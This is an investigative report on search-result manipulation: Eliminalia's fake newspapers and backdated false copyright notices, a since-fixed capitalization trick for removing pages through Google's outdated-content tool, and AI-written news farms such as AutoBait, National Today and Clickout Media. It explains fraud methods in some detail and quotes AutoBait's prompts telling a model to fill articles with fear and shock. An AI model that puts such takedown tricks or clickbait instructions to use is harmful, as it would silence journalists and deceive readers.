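Area S.p.A., an Italian surveillance company, agreed in 2014 to pay the US Commerce Department $100,000 to settle charges that it had improperly sold American-made equipment to Syria. It later paid Eliminalia at least €100,000 to remove 72 news reports about the matter. Soon after the companies signed the contract, Area's name began appearing in articles about K-pop, blockchain, a dance school and the martial art sambo. Area told OCCRP that it had hired Eliminalia to remove content by legal means only, and that it did so because the coverage was often incorrect and presumed its guilt.

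The subject of such an article hardly mattered as long as the client's name was in the headline. Google limited how many listings it showed from one site, so Eliminalia spread the articles across more than 600 sites. The sites had names such as CNN News Today, London New Times and Le Monde France, and looked like working newspapers because they carried news stolen from the Daily Mail, Le Parisien and others. Among the stolen articles, OCCRP counted at least 3,800 that prominently featured clients' names, or about six per site.

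Some of the fake sites copied nearly all of a single real site. *Dark Ops Undercovered*, by the Swedish nonprofit Qurium, which hosts and protects independent news sites, describes copies of Maka Angola, an anti-corruption site. The copies pulled in new stories automatically, but a filter left out any that a client had paid to hide.

New sites also need links. In July 2022 somebody posted about 7,000 comments on a little-used forum for Black students at a community college in Massachusetts. The comments contained more than two million links to the fake sites, many of them routed through Stanford University, NASA and the Federal Highway Administration. These institutions' websites had a flaw called an open redirect, which lets anyone write an address that begins with the institution's name but sends the visitor somewhere else. Ranking software might treat such links as referrals from a university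 or a government agency. A Google spokesperson said that creating links does not guarantee a better rank.

### How Qurium traced the sites

From November 2020, supposed lawyers wrote to Qurium asking it to take down articles about corruption in Angola. One email, sent to a Dutch internet provider in February 2021, came from a "Raul Soto" who claimed to work in the European Commission's legal department. His address was a rented office opposite a Commission building. The email's header, which records its route, led to an internet address in Ukraine, where badly configured services displayed the name "ELIMINALIA KIEV". Servers at neighboring internet addresses held almost 300 fake newspapers. They belonged to World Intelligence, a company registered to Eliminalia's founder, Dídac Sánchez.

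Qurium published this in April 2021 and expected Eliminalia to stop. Nine months later it found more fake newspapers, this time in the name of a "Douglas Williams" of Communication Media Group, on the Caribbean island of Nevis (Qurium, *How a K-POP artist made us go down the CMG rabbit hole*, 2023). Their internet addresses were adjacent, and hosting records assigned them to Maidan Holdings, Eliminalia's parent company. In January 2023, Qurium found that one of the sites, Computer News, had passed from "Williams" to Mariia Ladovchyna, the director of Eliminalia in Ukraine, and was still publishing articles about Area (Qurium, 2023).

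Ladovchyna's name ties only a small part of the network to Eliminalia, as Rueckert acknowledges. The hosting records link much more of it to the firm, and the leaked emails show that the firm sold this kind of work. In 2019 an employee offered a client "neutral or positive" articles about an invented distinguished professional who shared the client's name, a tactic Epstein's team had also used.

### What happened to the rankings

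The best evidence on rankings concerns Hernán Gabriel Westmann, a businessman whom Argentine authorities accused in 2017 of laundering money for a Mexican drug cartel. A court dismissed the charges two years later for insufficient evidence. When Eliminalia's staff searched Google for his name on 8 March 2021, the top five results were all about the charges. Within months, sites that claimed to be Ecuadorian newspapers were quoting Westmann on philosophy, football and the personality of the Chihuahua. When the Post searched for his full name in January 2023, two of these articles were among the top results. Of the 86 stories Eliminalia had targeted for removal, 48 were no longer available.

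The results clearly changed, but the reason is harder to tell. Editors have a good reason to take down a report of charges that a court has thrown out, and some of the 48 pages may have disappeared with age. Westmann said he did not know how the firm had done it. He said he had never agreed to the fake stories, and he withheld part of the €15,000 fee because some were still online.

### How a false copyright claim works

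Eliminalia's other method relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American law. Section 512 protects web hosts and search engines from damages when their users infringe copyright, as long as they promptly remove the material, or the link to it, once a copyright owner notifies them. The notice must identify the original work and the page that copies it, and include a signature and contact details. The sender does not have to provide proof, but must state that the notice is accurate and that they believe in good faith that the use is unauthorized. They must also swear, under penalty of perjury, that they own the copyright or act for the owner.

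A search engine may refuse a notice, but it then loses its legal protection for that page and may have to pay damages if the claim is valid. A single news article earns Google almost nothing, so removing the link before checking the claim is usually cheaper.

A false copyright notice needs to point to an "original" that was supposedly copied. In December 2019, Eliminalia targeted a Radio Universidad de Chile article that listed doctors involved in torture under Pinochet. It pasted the text into a fake news site called Ultima Hora, backdated the copy to 18 August 2013, and complained that the radio station had stolen it. The copy seems to be the source to anyone who compares only the dates. But Eliminalia had registered the site in April 2019, more than five years after the article's supposed date.

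The firm was no more careful in its notices against Geri Ungurean, a retired blogger in Maryland. She had criticized executive pay at a Chicago charity, which says it never hired Eliminalia. The companies that claimed to own her posts gave the addresses of Los Angeles City Hall, a museum in New York and a noodle shop in Kansas. Ungurean learned of the notices from a Post reporter.

A publisher can reply with a counter-notice, but must give a real name and address, swear under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court. The host must then wait 10 to 14 business days before restoring the page, in case the claimant sues. Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022) argues that the risk of a perjury conviction frightens many people into accepting the removal, even when their material was legal. The sender of a false notice runs little risk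 because the name on it is invented.

In 2018 Daniel Sánchez, a reporter at the small Mexican site Página 66, wrote about a surveillance company with a state contract. The company's parent later hired Eliminalia to target 13 links, including his article. In January 2020 his American web host received a copyright notice citing a backdated copy of the article, and told him to remove the article or lose the whole site. He appealed unsuccessfully and took the article down. A counter-notice could have led to a court case in Arizona, which neither he nor the press freedom groups helping him could afford.

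Qurium traced 92 complaints that Eliminalia sent to Google between May 2019 and March 2021. According to the second part of Qurium's *Dark Ops Undercovered*, 72% of the complaints concerned articles that were still online. That figure is weak evidence of whether searchers could find the articles, because a notice to Google removes a page from the search results but leaves the page itself online.

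### Counting false notices

Qurium could do this because of Lumen, a database at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center that has collected takedown notices since 2002. By 2023 it held more than 25 million notices and was receiving more than 7,000 a day. Shreya Tewari, a research fellow on the project, found nearly 34,000 that looked like attempts to abuse the law with backdated copies. That is about one in 700 of the notices in the database, but she was looking for only one kind of abuse, so the total share of abusive notices is probably higher. Tewari told the Post that the scale of the fraud was unknown but huge and growing.

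Others have used Lumen to find fraudulent notices by searching for their wording. *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024), by the British think tank Tax Policy Associates, describes how the group searched for the odd phrase "completely infringing" after two notices used it about one of its articles. The search found 180 notices with identical text, each from a fake company with "Media Corporation" in its name. The group could not tell whether Eliminalia was behind them. Lumen also holds court orders. According to Harvard Law School's *Shine on*, the law professor Eugene Volokh reviewed 700 of these orders, which people had submitted to Google, judged nearly 200 highly suspect and confirmed 80 as forgeries.

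### Since the leak

La Marea's *El ‘método Eliminalia’ para borrar información sigue vigente* (2024) reports that Eliminalia was still working after its exposure, under the names iData Protection and World Delete. In July 2023 a lawyer at the Peruvian publisher El Comercio received a pseudonymous demand to remove an article about a man under investigation for money laundering. The lawyer refused, and La Marea traced the demand to Eliminalia's offices. The following year Qurium traced a false notice against another Peruvian outlet, Ojo Público, to Initiatrix Technologies, an Indian company it names in *The “Delete Negative Links” Industry*.

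The best-documented recent case began in March 2025, when the journalists' cooperative Investigate Europe and its partners linked the gambling company Soft2bet to more than 100 blacklisted betting sites. Google soon received over 50 copyright notices against the articles. Peigné (2025) reports in *Frivolous Google copyright claims ‘censor’ Investigate Europe gambling exposé* that in 39 of them, the sender posed as Investigate Europe and accused its partners, or others who quoted the findings, of copying it. Other senders posted backdated copies of the articles on Tumblr and deleted them once Google had removed the real ones from its results. Partners in Malta, Poland, Greece and Estonia lost pages from Google's results, although Investigate Europe's own version stayed. The partners got their pages back by filing counter-notices, but more false notices followed.

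In Estonia, advertising also helped bury the coverage. Six days before the news site Delfi received its notice, someone bought promotional content about Soft2bet on the same site, so readers who searched for Delfi's coverage would have found the advertisement. Nobody has shown who sent the notices. Soft2bet did not answer questions about them and has denied any wrongdoing over its casinos. Google said it generally identifies false claimants only to law enforcement.

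The Baltic research center BECID calls such campaigns "digital reputation washing". Its *Defamation Through Disinformation and “Digital Reputation Washing” via Google* draws on reporting by Eesti Ekspress, a newspaper from Delfi's publisher. It describes people with links to pro-Kremlin influence operations who used imitation news sites and false copyright complaints to hide their own activities and spread false accusations against innocent people. The same tools can therefore add damaging pages to someone's search results as well as remove them.

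By 2026, takedown prices varied widely. In *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world*, Waugh (2026) found freelancers offering takedown notices for as little as €20 each. The article appeared in Press Gazette, a trade publication that had itself lost two stories from Google after such notices. Getting a whole YouTube channel deleted costs far more. When the Georgian news outlet Monitori lost its channel that summer, a reporter posed as a customer and wrote to one of the complainants. He said that his agency in India charged $3,000 to $5,000, and confirmed, "I terminated this channel". After she revealed who she was, he offered to withdraw his complaints for $380 per video. According to OCCRP's *‘I terminated this channel’* (2026), he did not know who had ordered the job because the client had used a middleman. YouTube restored the channel.

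### The flaw in Google's tool for outdated pages

In 2025 someone removed articles from Google's results without making a legal claim. Google lets anyone report a page that no longer exists, so that it can drop the dead link. Google's help page, *Refresh Outdated Content tool*, tells people not to use the tool for live pages. But Google's removal system ignored capitalization in addresses, while web servers often treat capital and small letters as different. An attacker could change the capitalization in a live article's address, for example from "anatomy" to "anAtomy", and report the altered address. Google's crawler would get an error there, and Google would drop the real article from its results.

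The Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American nonprofit, discovered this when one of its own articles vanished from Google. Even a search for the exact headline did not find it, while Bing and DuckDuckGo listed it first. The article concerned a technology executive's efforts to silence Jack Poulson, a journalist who had reported the executive's arrest, which never led to charges. Whenever Google restored the article, someone submitted a new spelling. The foundation's *Censorship whac-a-mole* reports nine requests against its article and 21 against two of Poulson's, all between 7 May and 23 June 2025. The matching dates suggest one culprit, but Google keeps no record of who uses the tool, and the executive did not reply to the foundation's questions.

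Google fixed the flaw and said it had affected "a tiny fraction of websites", without giving a number. Search Engine Journal reports that the company had known about it since 2023, when Google's search liaison responded to a public complaint about this kind of abuse by saying the company would look into it. Two days after the foundation published its account, someone tried unsuccessfully to use the same trick on that article.

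### Proposals for reform

The copyright process is harder to fix, because most people who use it have a real complaint. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, an American think tank, told Waugh that every platform should publish the notices it receives, as Google does but Meta does not. She also wants prosecutors to enforce the penalties for false claims, which as far as she can tell they have never done in a case involving journalists. She argues that anyone who files against a news outlet should have to provide evidence of copyright, and that platforms could limit how many claims a sender may file at once. Pedro Dias, who used to work on search quality at Google, thinks the company should check senders' identities. He says automation and AI let people file 1,000 claims and be satisfied if ten succeed.

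Google says it wants to keep reporting easy for copyright owners, and that the vast majority of its removals come from senders with a record of valid notices. A cap would hurt film studios most, because they have thousands of pirated copies to report. Stricter rules on proof would add to the burden on newspapers, which also own copyrights. Dominic Young, who runs the company Axate, complains that the law already leaves publishers to search the entire internet for stolen copies of their work, with no real prospect of compensation.

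Requiring evidence would not necessarily stop the fraud, because Eliminalia registered other people's articles with Safe Creative, a copyright registration service, and then used them in its complaints. Heavier penalties would deter only people prosecutors can find, and one of Eliminalia's claimants listed Los Angeles City Hall as a home address.

A simpler check is to compare the date on the supposed original with its site's registration date. This would have exposed the Ultima Hora copy immediately. But research cited by Radsch suggests that Google has about 100 reviewers for more than a million requests a day, or about three seconds per request for each reviewer, so software would have to do the checking. The check would also miss backdated posts on Tumblr, because Tumblr is older than most of the articles at issue. Google told Peigné that it already looks for backdating, yet in the spring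 of 2025 backdated Tumblr posts still got articles about Soft2bet removed from its results.

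## AI-written news sites and Google's attempts to remove them

Eliminalia filled its fake newspapers with articles copied word for word. A publisher could find the copies by searching for a sentence from the original. A language model can reword a stolen article in seconds, so the same search finds nothing. Thousands of news sites now fill their pages this way. Most exist to earn advertising money, largely from readers sent by Google, rather than to protect a client.

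### Jean-Marc Manach's list

At the start of 2024, Google Alerts began sending Jean-Marc Manach, an investigative journalist at the French news site Next, to sites he had never heard of. The journalists named on them did not exist, and the articles were translated from outlets such as Politico or paraphrased from other people's reporting. Manach's list of these sites grew from about 75 in May 2024 to more than 500 in December and 1,000 in February 2025, according to *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026). It had passed 4,000 by that July, when Waugh interviewed him for *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (2025). A year later it held more than 15,000 sites in French, plus about 1,500 in English and a few hundred in other languages.

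Manach does not use AI detectors, programs that estimate from the wording whether a model wrote a text, because he finds that they too often flag human writing and miss AI writing. He gives more weight to a site's records. He checks whether its authors exist anywhere else and how much they publish, and has seen one journalist's name on 500 articles in a day. He looks up the publisher in the site's legal notice, the owner in the public register of domain names, and the advertising ID, a code ad networks use to identify whom to pay. Owners often use one ID for all their sites, so a single confirmed case can lead him to dozens more. He also checks the articles for heavy formatting, question-and-answer lists and a chatbot's tone, but he wants several signs before concluding that a site is AI-written.

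Fewer than 300 operators launched more than three-quarters of the sites. Most are SEO professionals working alone or in tiny companies. About 100 of them run more than 20 sites each, and Manach told Jordaan that some networks have more than 100 sites, and some more than 10,000. If his list includes every site in a network of more than 10,000, one operator runs most of the listed sites. The list's growth from 4,000 to 15,000 sites may then have come more from a few very large networks than from many new operators.

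### What the list may miss or wrongly include

Next counts a site if generative AI writes its content "en tout ou partie" (wholly or partly), according to GESTE's *Un quart des Français consultent des sites générés par l’IA* (2025), a press release by a French association of online publishers. Read literally, that definition would cover a newspaper that uses a model to write its weather reports. Manach keeps the list secret because operators tend to move to new addresses once exposed. Outsiders can check individual sites with Next's free browser extension, which warns readers when they open a listed site, but they cannot work out how often the list is wrong.

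It can be hard to judge whether a news site is written by AI. *Rapport d'information*, a French Senate report (Lafon, Evren and Robert, 2026), describes the case of Varactu.fr, a local news site in the south of France. The site published far more than its small newsroom seemed able to write, and the daily Var-Matin accused it of rewriting exclusive stories within minutes. Varactu.fr replied that it used AI only to improve presentation. In November 2025, the official committee that registers online news services recognised the site for six months as a legal precaution, because the committee had no infallible way to detect AI writing. It refused to renew the recognition in May 2026, citing a lack of journalistic treatment caused by the use of AI. The committee took about six months to settle the status of this one site, and Manach has listed some 15,000 sites.

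The list probably misses sites too. Tracing ownership works well on networks of sites but poorly on a single site with a careful owner. Some operators now give their invented journalists LinkedIn profiles, which defeats the simplest check. Manach also looks mainly at French sites, although some operators have told him that the French market is overcrowded and that they are moving into other countries. Some of the list's growth reflects more searching, since his journalism students helped early on and fact-checkers from the newspaper Libération joined later in 2024.

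### NewsGuard's narrower count

NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, had started counting AI-written news sites a year before Manach. It found 49 in seven languages in April 2023, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. By March 2026 the total was 3,006, more than double the total a year earlier, and NewsGuard (2026) said it was adding 300 to 500 a month. Jordaan gives 3,749 for July, which would be an increase of only about 180 a month, though the rate would be higher if the July figure was already some weeks old.

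A site makes this list if AI produces a substantial portion of its content, the site does not clearly disclose this, and an average reader would likely think people wrote the articles. A detector made by Pangram Labs identifies candidate sites, and analysts check them and remove false positives.

Manach has listed four times as many sites in French alone as NewsGuard has in 16 languages. NewsGuard's stricter definition explains some of the gap, and Manach's method probably does too, since he can add a whole network at once through a shared owner or advertising ID. NewsGuard has a commercial reason to stress the problem, because it sells its list to advertisers who want to avoid such sites, and Next has built much of its recent reporting on the subject. Still, the two groups worked separately, one with a detector and one without, and both found thousands of sites and fast growth. There is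 little doubt that these sites are numerous, but the count depends heavily on the definition.

### Discover, advertising and links

Most operators want their articles to appear in Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles in Google's app and on Android phones. A site that succeeds there can earn hundreds or thousands of dollars a day from advertisements on its pages. Google's AdSense service supplies these advertisements, so Google sends the readers and also takes a share of the revenue. Manach thinks the business grew so fast in France because early operators sold YouTube tutorials in 2023 and 2024 on how to "hack" Discover with generative AI.

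Alarming stories attract clicks whether or not they are true. Discover recommended articles claiming that banknotes would disappear from France in October 2025, and that the government would take money from savings accounts to pay for the war in Ukraine. According to Manach, two operators made more than $2 million in three months from one English-language site. He believes, though only Google could confirm it, that Discover's software counted the time readers spent on a deceptive article as a sign of interest, when they were scrutinizing it and writing complaints.

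Few of the sites find many readers. *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA* (Krug and Manach, 2025) presents data from Médiamétrie, which measures French media audiences and followed the browsing of a panel of about 20,000 people. Of the 8,900 sites then on Next's list, only 251 had ever been among the 1,000 that Discover recommended most. The panel had visited 186 of those, which together reached 15.7 million people in October 2025, nearly a quarter of the population. But 87% of the visited sites had fewer than 250,000 visitors a month. The average visitor looked at three pages a day for 25 seconds each, compared with ten pages for 68 seconds each on news sites generally. Together, the generated sites had about 2.5% as many page views as the news sites.

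By April 2026 the audience had grown to 23 million a month, according to GESTE's *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026). GESTE calls this almost 40% of the French, but it is closer to 36% on the population base used in October. Part of the rise comes from a longer list of sites, since the second survey covered 232, including some that Microsoft's MSN portal had recommended. Most of the traffic in both surveys came from Google, 77% in the first and over 60% in the second.

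Discover shows articles without a search query, so a site that succeeds there does not push other pages down in search results. The operators also sell links, which do affect search rankings. An operator with a hundred news sites can sell a customer a link from each of them. Reputation firms bought links from networks like this long before language models existed. AI-generated sites have made these networks bigger and cheaper, but counting the sites does not show who buys the links or whether anyone has used them to bury a critical article.

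### The AutoBait prompts

Operators rarely reveal how they make their articles. In March 2026 the advertising-measurement firm DoubleVerify described a network of more than 200 sites, which it named AutoBait. The network's operators had left their instructions to the language model in the sites' JavaScript code. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* quotes some of these instructions. The model had to open each slideshow with the most shocking points, "anything that stops someone mid-scroll", and put fear, anger, shock or relief into every paragraph. It also had to make pictures that looked like casual phone photos taken by a real person.

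The articles often made no sense, but the operators only needed readers to open the pages, each of which carried several advertisements. Many of the domains had belonged to real publications whose owners let the registration lapse. One was connected to a financial blogger who had died. The new owner of a lapsed domain also gets its old standing and some of its old readers.

### What an automated news site costs

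In June 2024 a founder of 404 Media, a technology news site with a staff of four, tried to replace himself and his colleagues with an AI-written site. He hired a freelancer in Turkey through the marketplace Fiverr and had a working site, Prototype.Press, two days later. The work took him less than an hour. The site took stories from 404 Media, Wired, Forbes, CNET and The Verge, used ChatGPT to rewrite them, and published the results without anyone reading them first.

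The freelancer advertised $100 but charged $250 for a version that included AI. A year's hosting and a domain name cost $59.88, and a program that copies articles from other sites cost $42. Taxes and service fees added $13.75, for a total of $365.63. The total excludes OpenAI's charge for the rewriting, which depends on how much text the model processes.

On Monday, 17 June, Prototype.Press published 53 articles, while the four people at 404 Media publish two to six on a normal day. Each article would have cost $6.90 if the site had closed that evening, but just under two cents if it had continued at that rate for a year and published 19,345 articles. The same number would have cost about $290,000 at $15 each, a typical fee at the content farm Demand Media around 2010.

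AJ Kohn, an SEO consultant, estimated from sites he runs on the side that some automated sites earn $20 per thousand views, or two cents a view.

| Who made the article | Cost per article | Views needed at $20 per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Demand Media's freelancers | $15 | 750 |
| Prototype.Press, if it ran for one day | $6.90 | 345 |
| AutoBait | Up to $2.25 | 113 |
| Prototype.Press, if it ran for a year | About 2 cents | 1 |

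Demand Media needed software to predict which topics would earn back the writer's fee. An operator who needs only one view per article to cover its cost can publish everything and let Google find the few articles that attract readers. Kohn thought such a site could get 500,000 clicks before Google detected it, earning $10,000, or 27 times what Prototype.Press cost.

But Prototype.Press had almost no traffic, and its owner soon hid it from the public because it was copying other newsrooms' investigations. Some of the freelancer's sample sites carried pictures made to look like advertisements, apparently because he had built them only to attract customers. Sellers of these sites make money even if the buyers earn nothing from them.

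Much of the technology is also older than ChatGPT. The copying program has been on sale since 2011 and has sold almost 40,000 copies. Before language models, its users ran stolen text through a "spinner", which swaps words for synonyms and could produce comical results. 404 Media reported in *Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles* that one site promoted by Google News addressed "war of stars fans". ChatGPT's rewrites were in perfect English, and the founder found no factual errors in them. But they called him "the author" without naming him, and many ended with a platitude about balancing risks and benefits that was not in the original.

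Other automated sites make mistakes that a local editor would catch. London News North reported that a school in Enfield would become apartments for older people, but the school was in Enfield, Connecticut, not Enfield in north London. The site had apparently taken the story from a Connecticut newspaper. Tameez (2026) drew attention to the case in November in *A group of AI-generated local news websites is confusing British and American cities*.

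An automated site can also favor a particular person, though the one documented test went badly. According to his account in the AI Incident Database, Jack Brewster paid a developer $80 and spent $25 on a domain and hosting for a site about Ohio politics that supported the Senate candidate Bernie Moreno. The model inserted praise for Moreno into sports reports and obituaries. This was one cheap site with crude instructions, and better models would presumably promote a candidate more smoothly.

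### Google's rules of March 2024

Google announced three new spam policies in *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024). One forbids buying expired domains to exploit their existing reputation, as AutoBait's operators did. Another covers site reputation abuse, in which outsiders publish on an established site to benefit from its ranking. The third, against scaled content abuse, applies most directly to AI-generated news. It forbids producing large numbers of pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether people, software or both write them.

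This third policy replaced a rule against "spammy auto-generated content", according to Search Engine Journal's *An In-Depth Look At Google Spam Policies Updates And What Changed* (2024). The old rule depended on how a page was made, so an operator could argue that an editor had touched up every article. It also didn't cover content farms with human writers.

404 Media saw Google's decision not to ban AI writing, or at least rank it lower, as an invitation to flood Google News. But a ban would require Google to recognize AI writing reliably across billions of pages. Even a detector that was wrong about one human-written page in a hundred would penalize a huge number of innocent publishers. A ban would also penalize a small business that used a chatbot to edit its opening hours, while leaving worthless articles by human freelancers untouched. Google's *Why keeping spam out of Search is so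 important* explains that Google has long looked for spam in behavior more than in text, because a bad page can contain all the right words.

Google cannot directly test a site's purpose, so it has to infer it from signs such as the number of pages, how fast they appear and how much they copy. Nota News, an American company, launched AI-powered sites in two Virginia counties as a trial for a national network meant to bring news to places that had lost their local papers. That purpose was respectable, but the publisher of the Henrico Citizen, a local newspaper, found copied material in several of the stories, and the network closed in April 2026 after a reporter asked questions, according to Axios' *AI local news network shuts down after plagiarism found* (2026).

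The policy also shares Panda's weakness against reputation campaigns, since a dozen generated profiles of one executive hardly look like mass production.

### How Google enforces them

Google enforces the policies through automated systems and manual actions. The automated systems, which Google updates periodically, act on patterns across the whole web. The update that accompanied the new policies took up to two weeks to roll out (Search Engine Roundtable, 2024). In a manual action, a Google reviewer who finds that a site has broken a policy lowers its rank or removes it from the index.

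Discover and Google News have additional rules. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Manual Actions For News & Discover Policy Violations Updated* (2025) reports that between October and November 2024, Google added several deceptive practices to the violations for which it can take manual action there, and dropped an older entry on "artificial freshening". The additions fit the generated news sites well, since those sites invent reporters. Google made the change quietly, and an outsider spotted it.

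When Google announced the March 2024 changes, it expected them to cut low-quality and unoriginal content in search results by 40%. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the changes directly targeted poor AI-generated pages "designed to attract clicks". In July 2025 Google told Waugh that its systems kept the "vast majority" of mass-produced, low-quality content out of Discover and kept Search "99% spam-free".

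Nobody outside Google can check these figures, since they depend on what Google counts as spam. Even if only one result in a hundred is spam, as the last figure implies, a page of ten results will still contain a spam link about one time in ten. The claim about Discover is hard to reconcile with Manach's finding that almost a fifth of the 1,000 news sites Discover recommended most that summer were AI-generated. Both could be true if Google stops most attempts but the successful ones are recommended very often, or if Google does not regard many of Manach's sites as spam.

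### National Today

The biggest removal that outsiders have described in detail came in spring 2026 and involved National Today, which had added a section of local news for towns across the United States. Glenn Gabe, an SEO consultant who studies Google's penalties, found more than 850,000 of its pages in Google's index, all AI-generated articles. Some ranked in Google News and in Top Stories, the box of news links above the ordinary results. Gabe describes the episode in GSQi's *When “Mt. AI” crumbles, ChatGPT can follow*.

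Futurism, an American technology news site, reported that the section was rewriting other outlets' journalism without credit, sometimes lifting direct quotations. Its reporters tried to count one day's articles and lost count at around 300, according to Bernstein (2026), in *An AI 'News' Site Published 850,000 Fake Local Stories. Then It Vanished*. At 300 articles a day, the section would have needed nearly eight years to publish 850,000, so it must have published far faster at least some of the time. Demand Media would have needed about six months to produce that many at its peak of 5,000 pieces a day, and at $15 each they would have cost almost $13 million.

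National Today is a project of TOP Agency, a public relations firm. AMPLIFY (2026), a rival agency, pointed this out in a press release that warned of "widespread AI content theft". TOP Agency could have used a news section of this size to publish favorable stories about its clients, but neither Gabe's analysis nor the press release offers evidence that it did. AMPLIFY also had an obvious interest in embarrassing a competitor.

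Soon after Futurism's article appeared, the whole section disappeared from Google's index. Gabe attributes this to a manual action for scaled content abuse. He had only ranking data to work from, as an outsider, but the pattern supports his explanation. Google dropped one folder and left the rest of National Today in place, while an automated update would have hit many sites at once.

The section then disappeared from Google's AI answers, which draw on the same index. Gabe also tested questions for which ChatGPT had cited the section, and almost all of those citations were gone on both free and paid accounts. ChatGPT can use Google's results when it searches the web, so he concluded that a Google penalty can also affect a competitor's chatbot. A few citations remained, perhaps because ChatGPT had found those pages through Bing.

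This evidence is only suggestive. Gabe tested a limited number of questions and does not give a total, and some of the citations would have disappeared anyway because local news goes out of date. His best evidence is that ChatGPT still cited National Today's pages outside the removed section. A problem with the whole site should have affected those pages too.

### Removal after publicity

Gabe, a consultant, noticed National Today's rise while studying a Google update from March, before Futurism wrote about it, and wondered how long it would last. Google presumably had the data to see the surge too, but it kept the section in its index until the press described it. Bernstein, who runs an SEO agency, argues from this that Google mostly catches the sites that somebody points out.

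Other closures followed inquiries by journalists rather than action by Google. Brown Brothers Media, which buys struggling news sites and turns them over to AI, stopped publishing in September 2026 after an investigation by Futurism, though *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) notes that the halt might be temporary. Nota also shut down when a reporter asked questions.

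These cases cannot show how much Google removes without prompting, because reporters write about the sites they have investigated, and the removal of an obscure content farm goes unreported. Kohn, who does not defend the sites, thinks Google has become quite good at spotting them. He told 404 Media that many of them work, but only "for a very short amount of time", and that this can be long enough to make a lot of money.

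How quickly Google removes these sites therefore matters more than how many it eventually removes. At Kohn's figure of $20 per thousand views, Prototype.Press would have earned back its cost after about 18,300 views, less than one view per article in a year's output. An operator whose site is removed after that has made a profit and can start again under another name for the price of a domain and hosting.

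Google does not always act quickly, even after a site has been publicized. In June 2026 Saul Westbrook pointed out Facebook Answers, a directory of AI-written summaries that Facebook had built from its users' public posts. When Gabe looked in November, Google's index contained more than six million of the directory's pages, seven times as many as National Today's section had at its peak, and they ranked for millions of queries.

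## Clickout Media and The Wire by Acutus: AI-written news with a paying interest behind it

Most of the sites on Manach's list earn money from whatever advertisements appear beside their articles, so their owners hardly care what the articles are about. In 2026, reporters exposed two English-language operations with more specific interests. Clickout Media, a British search marketing company, bought established news sites and filled them with AI-written articles and links to online casinos. The Wire by Acutus, an American site with no visible staff, published AI-written articles that often suited the clients of a public relations firm.

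### The sites Clickout bought

Clickout rarely puts its name on its sites. A former employee thought it might own as many as 300, Waugh (2026) reports in *The SEO parasites buying, exploiting and ultimately killing online newsbrands*, the first of several Press Gazette investigations that year. One owner sold his sports site in 2024 without knowing that the buyer was Clickout. He dealt with a stranger with "little digital footprint", who paid quickly and in full.

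The money comes from casinos. Kristoffer Holten, a Danish SEO specialist whom Waugh believes is linked to the company, said on a podcast in 2023 that firms like Clickout can receive up to 35% of what gamblers lose. Clickout reportedly paid at least £12 million for the trade publication Gambling Insider. At 35%, the site's readers would have to lose about £34 million for the commission to cover that price.

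Many of the articles promote "non-Gamstop" casinos. Gamstop is a British service that blocks problem gamblers from signing up to casinos, but offshore casinos outside the scheme still take their bets. Someone who searches for a non-Gamstop casino may well have tried to stop gambling.

Former staff described a gradual change after each purchase. Some writers kept covering their usual subjects, which they believed was meant to preserve the site's reputation, while others had to write about casinos. Some earned as little as $1,200 a month for eight articles a day, or about $7 an article, roughly half of what Demand Media typically paid around 2010. Then AI-generated articles appeared under the names of reporters who did not seem to exist. By early 2026, Clickout was replacing most of the remaining writers.

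She Kicks, the website of Britain's oldest women's football magazine, published articles under the name Isabella Torres. Press Gazette's *AI reporters churn out error-strewn stories for football websites* (Waugh, 2026) describes the site's report on the 2026 Women's FA Cup final, which gave the score as 2–0 when Manchester City had won 4–0, named the wrong scorers, and quoted a manager who had left the club the year before. Another article named Matt Beard as Liverpool's manager, although he had left the job and since died. AI-detection software flagged Torres's portrait as generated, but this is weaker evidence than the errors because a real reporter might use a generated portrait but would know the score after watching the match.

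Clickout also used the name of a real journalist. Ben Touati, a freelance writer in Stockholm, lost his job at Clickout in March 2026 after refusing to let AI write his articles. In May he found five new articles under his byline, all published before working hours. He complained under European data protection law, and the company changed the byline. In July, 28 German-language casino articles appeared under his name on another site, Esports Insider, as Waugh (2026) reports in *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline*.

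Clickout did not answer most of Press Gazette's questions, but said in an email that it used "AI-assisted content where appropriate in tandem with human checks and edits" and was working to make its AI agents more accurate. It later denied owning Esports Insider, though several employees told Press Gazette that it ran the site. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports the denial in *AI articles appear under former Esports Insider writer’s byline*, an article drafted with AI and then edited.

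The company's accounts do little to clarify who owns what. Finixio, the legal entity behind Clickout, reported turnover of £40 million for the year to September 2024 and only £1.97 million for the following year. Finixio had dismissed all its employees by the end of 2024, according to the accounts, but Touati kept working for Clickout for more than a year after that. Much of the business may have moved to other companies.

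### Why a bought site's new pages rank

A casino review on Football Blog, which dates from 2004, has two advantages in Google's rankings over the same review on a new website. Football Blog's older pages have collected links for twenty years and pass some of their PageRank to new articles. Google also generally presumes that a new page matches the overall quality of the other pages on its domain.

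This presumption is sensible for honest publishers. A newspaper's report on an earthquake has no record ten minutes after publication, when readers already need it. But the presumption rests on what the previous owners published, so a buyer can benefit from it until the ranking software has enough data on the new pages. The benefit can be large. Google penalized Esports Insider in early 2026, and Clickout appealed. By June the site ranked first in Britain for "non-gamstop casino" and had an estimated 418,000 visits a month.

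### What the site reputation rule forbids

Google's rule on site reputation abuse, which it now calls its site reputation policy, applies when a site publishes someone else's content mainly to exploit the site's reputation. One of Google's examples is a medical site with a low-quality "best casinos" page supplied by an advertiser. Google allows syndicated news, readers' comments, opinion columns, properly labeled affiliate links, and advertisements that a publication promotes to its own readers.

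At first a publisher could defend such pages by showing that it supervised them. In November 2024, Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* ended that defense on the grounds that a host's involvement, however extensive, did not change who had produced the content.

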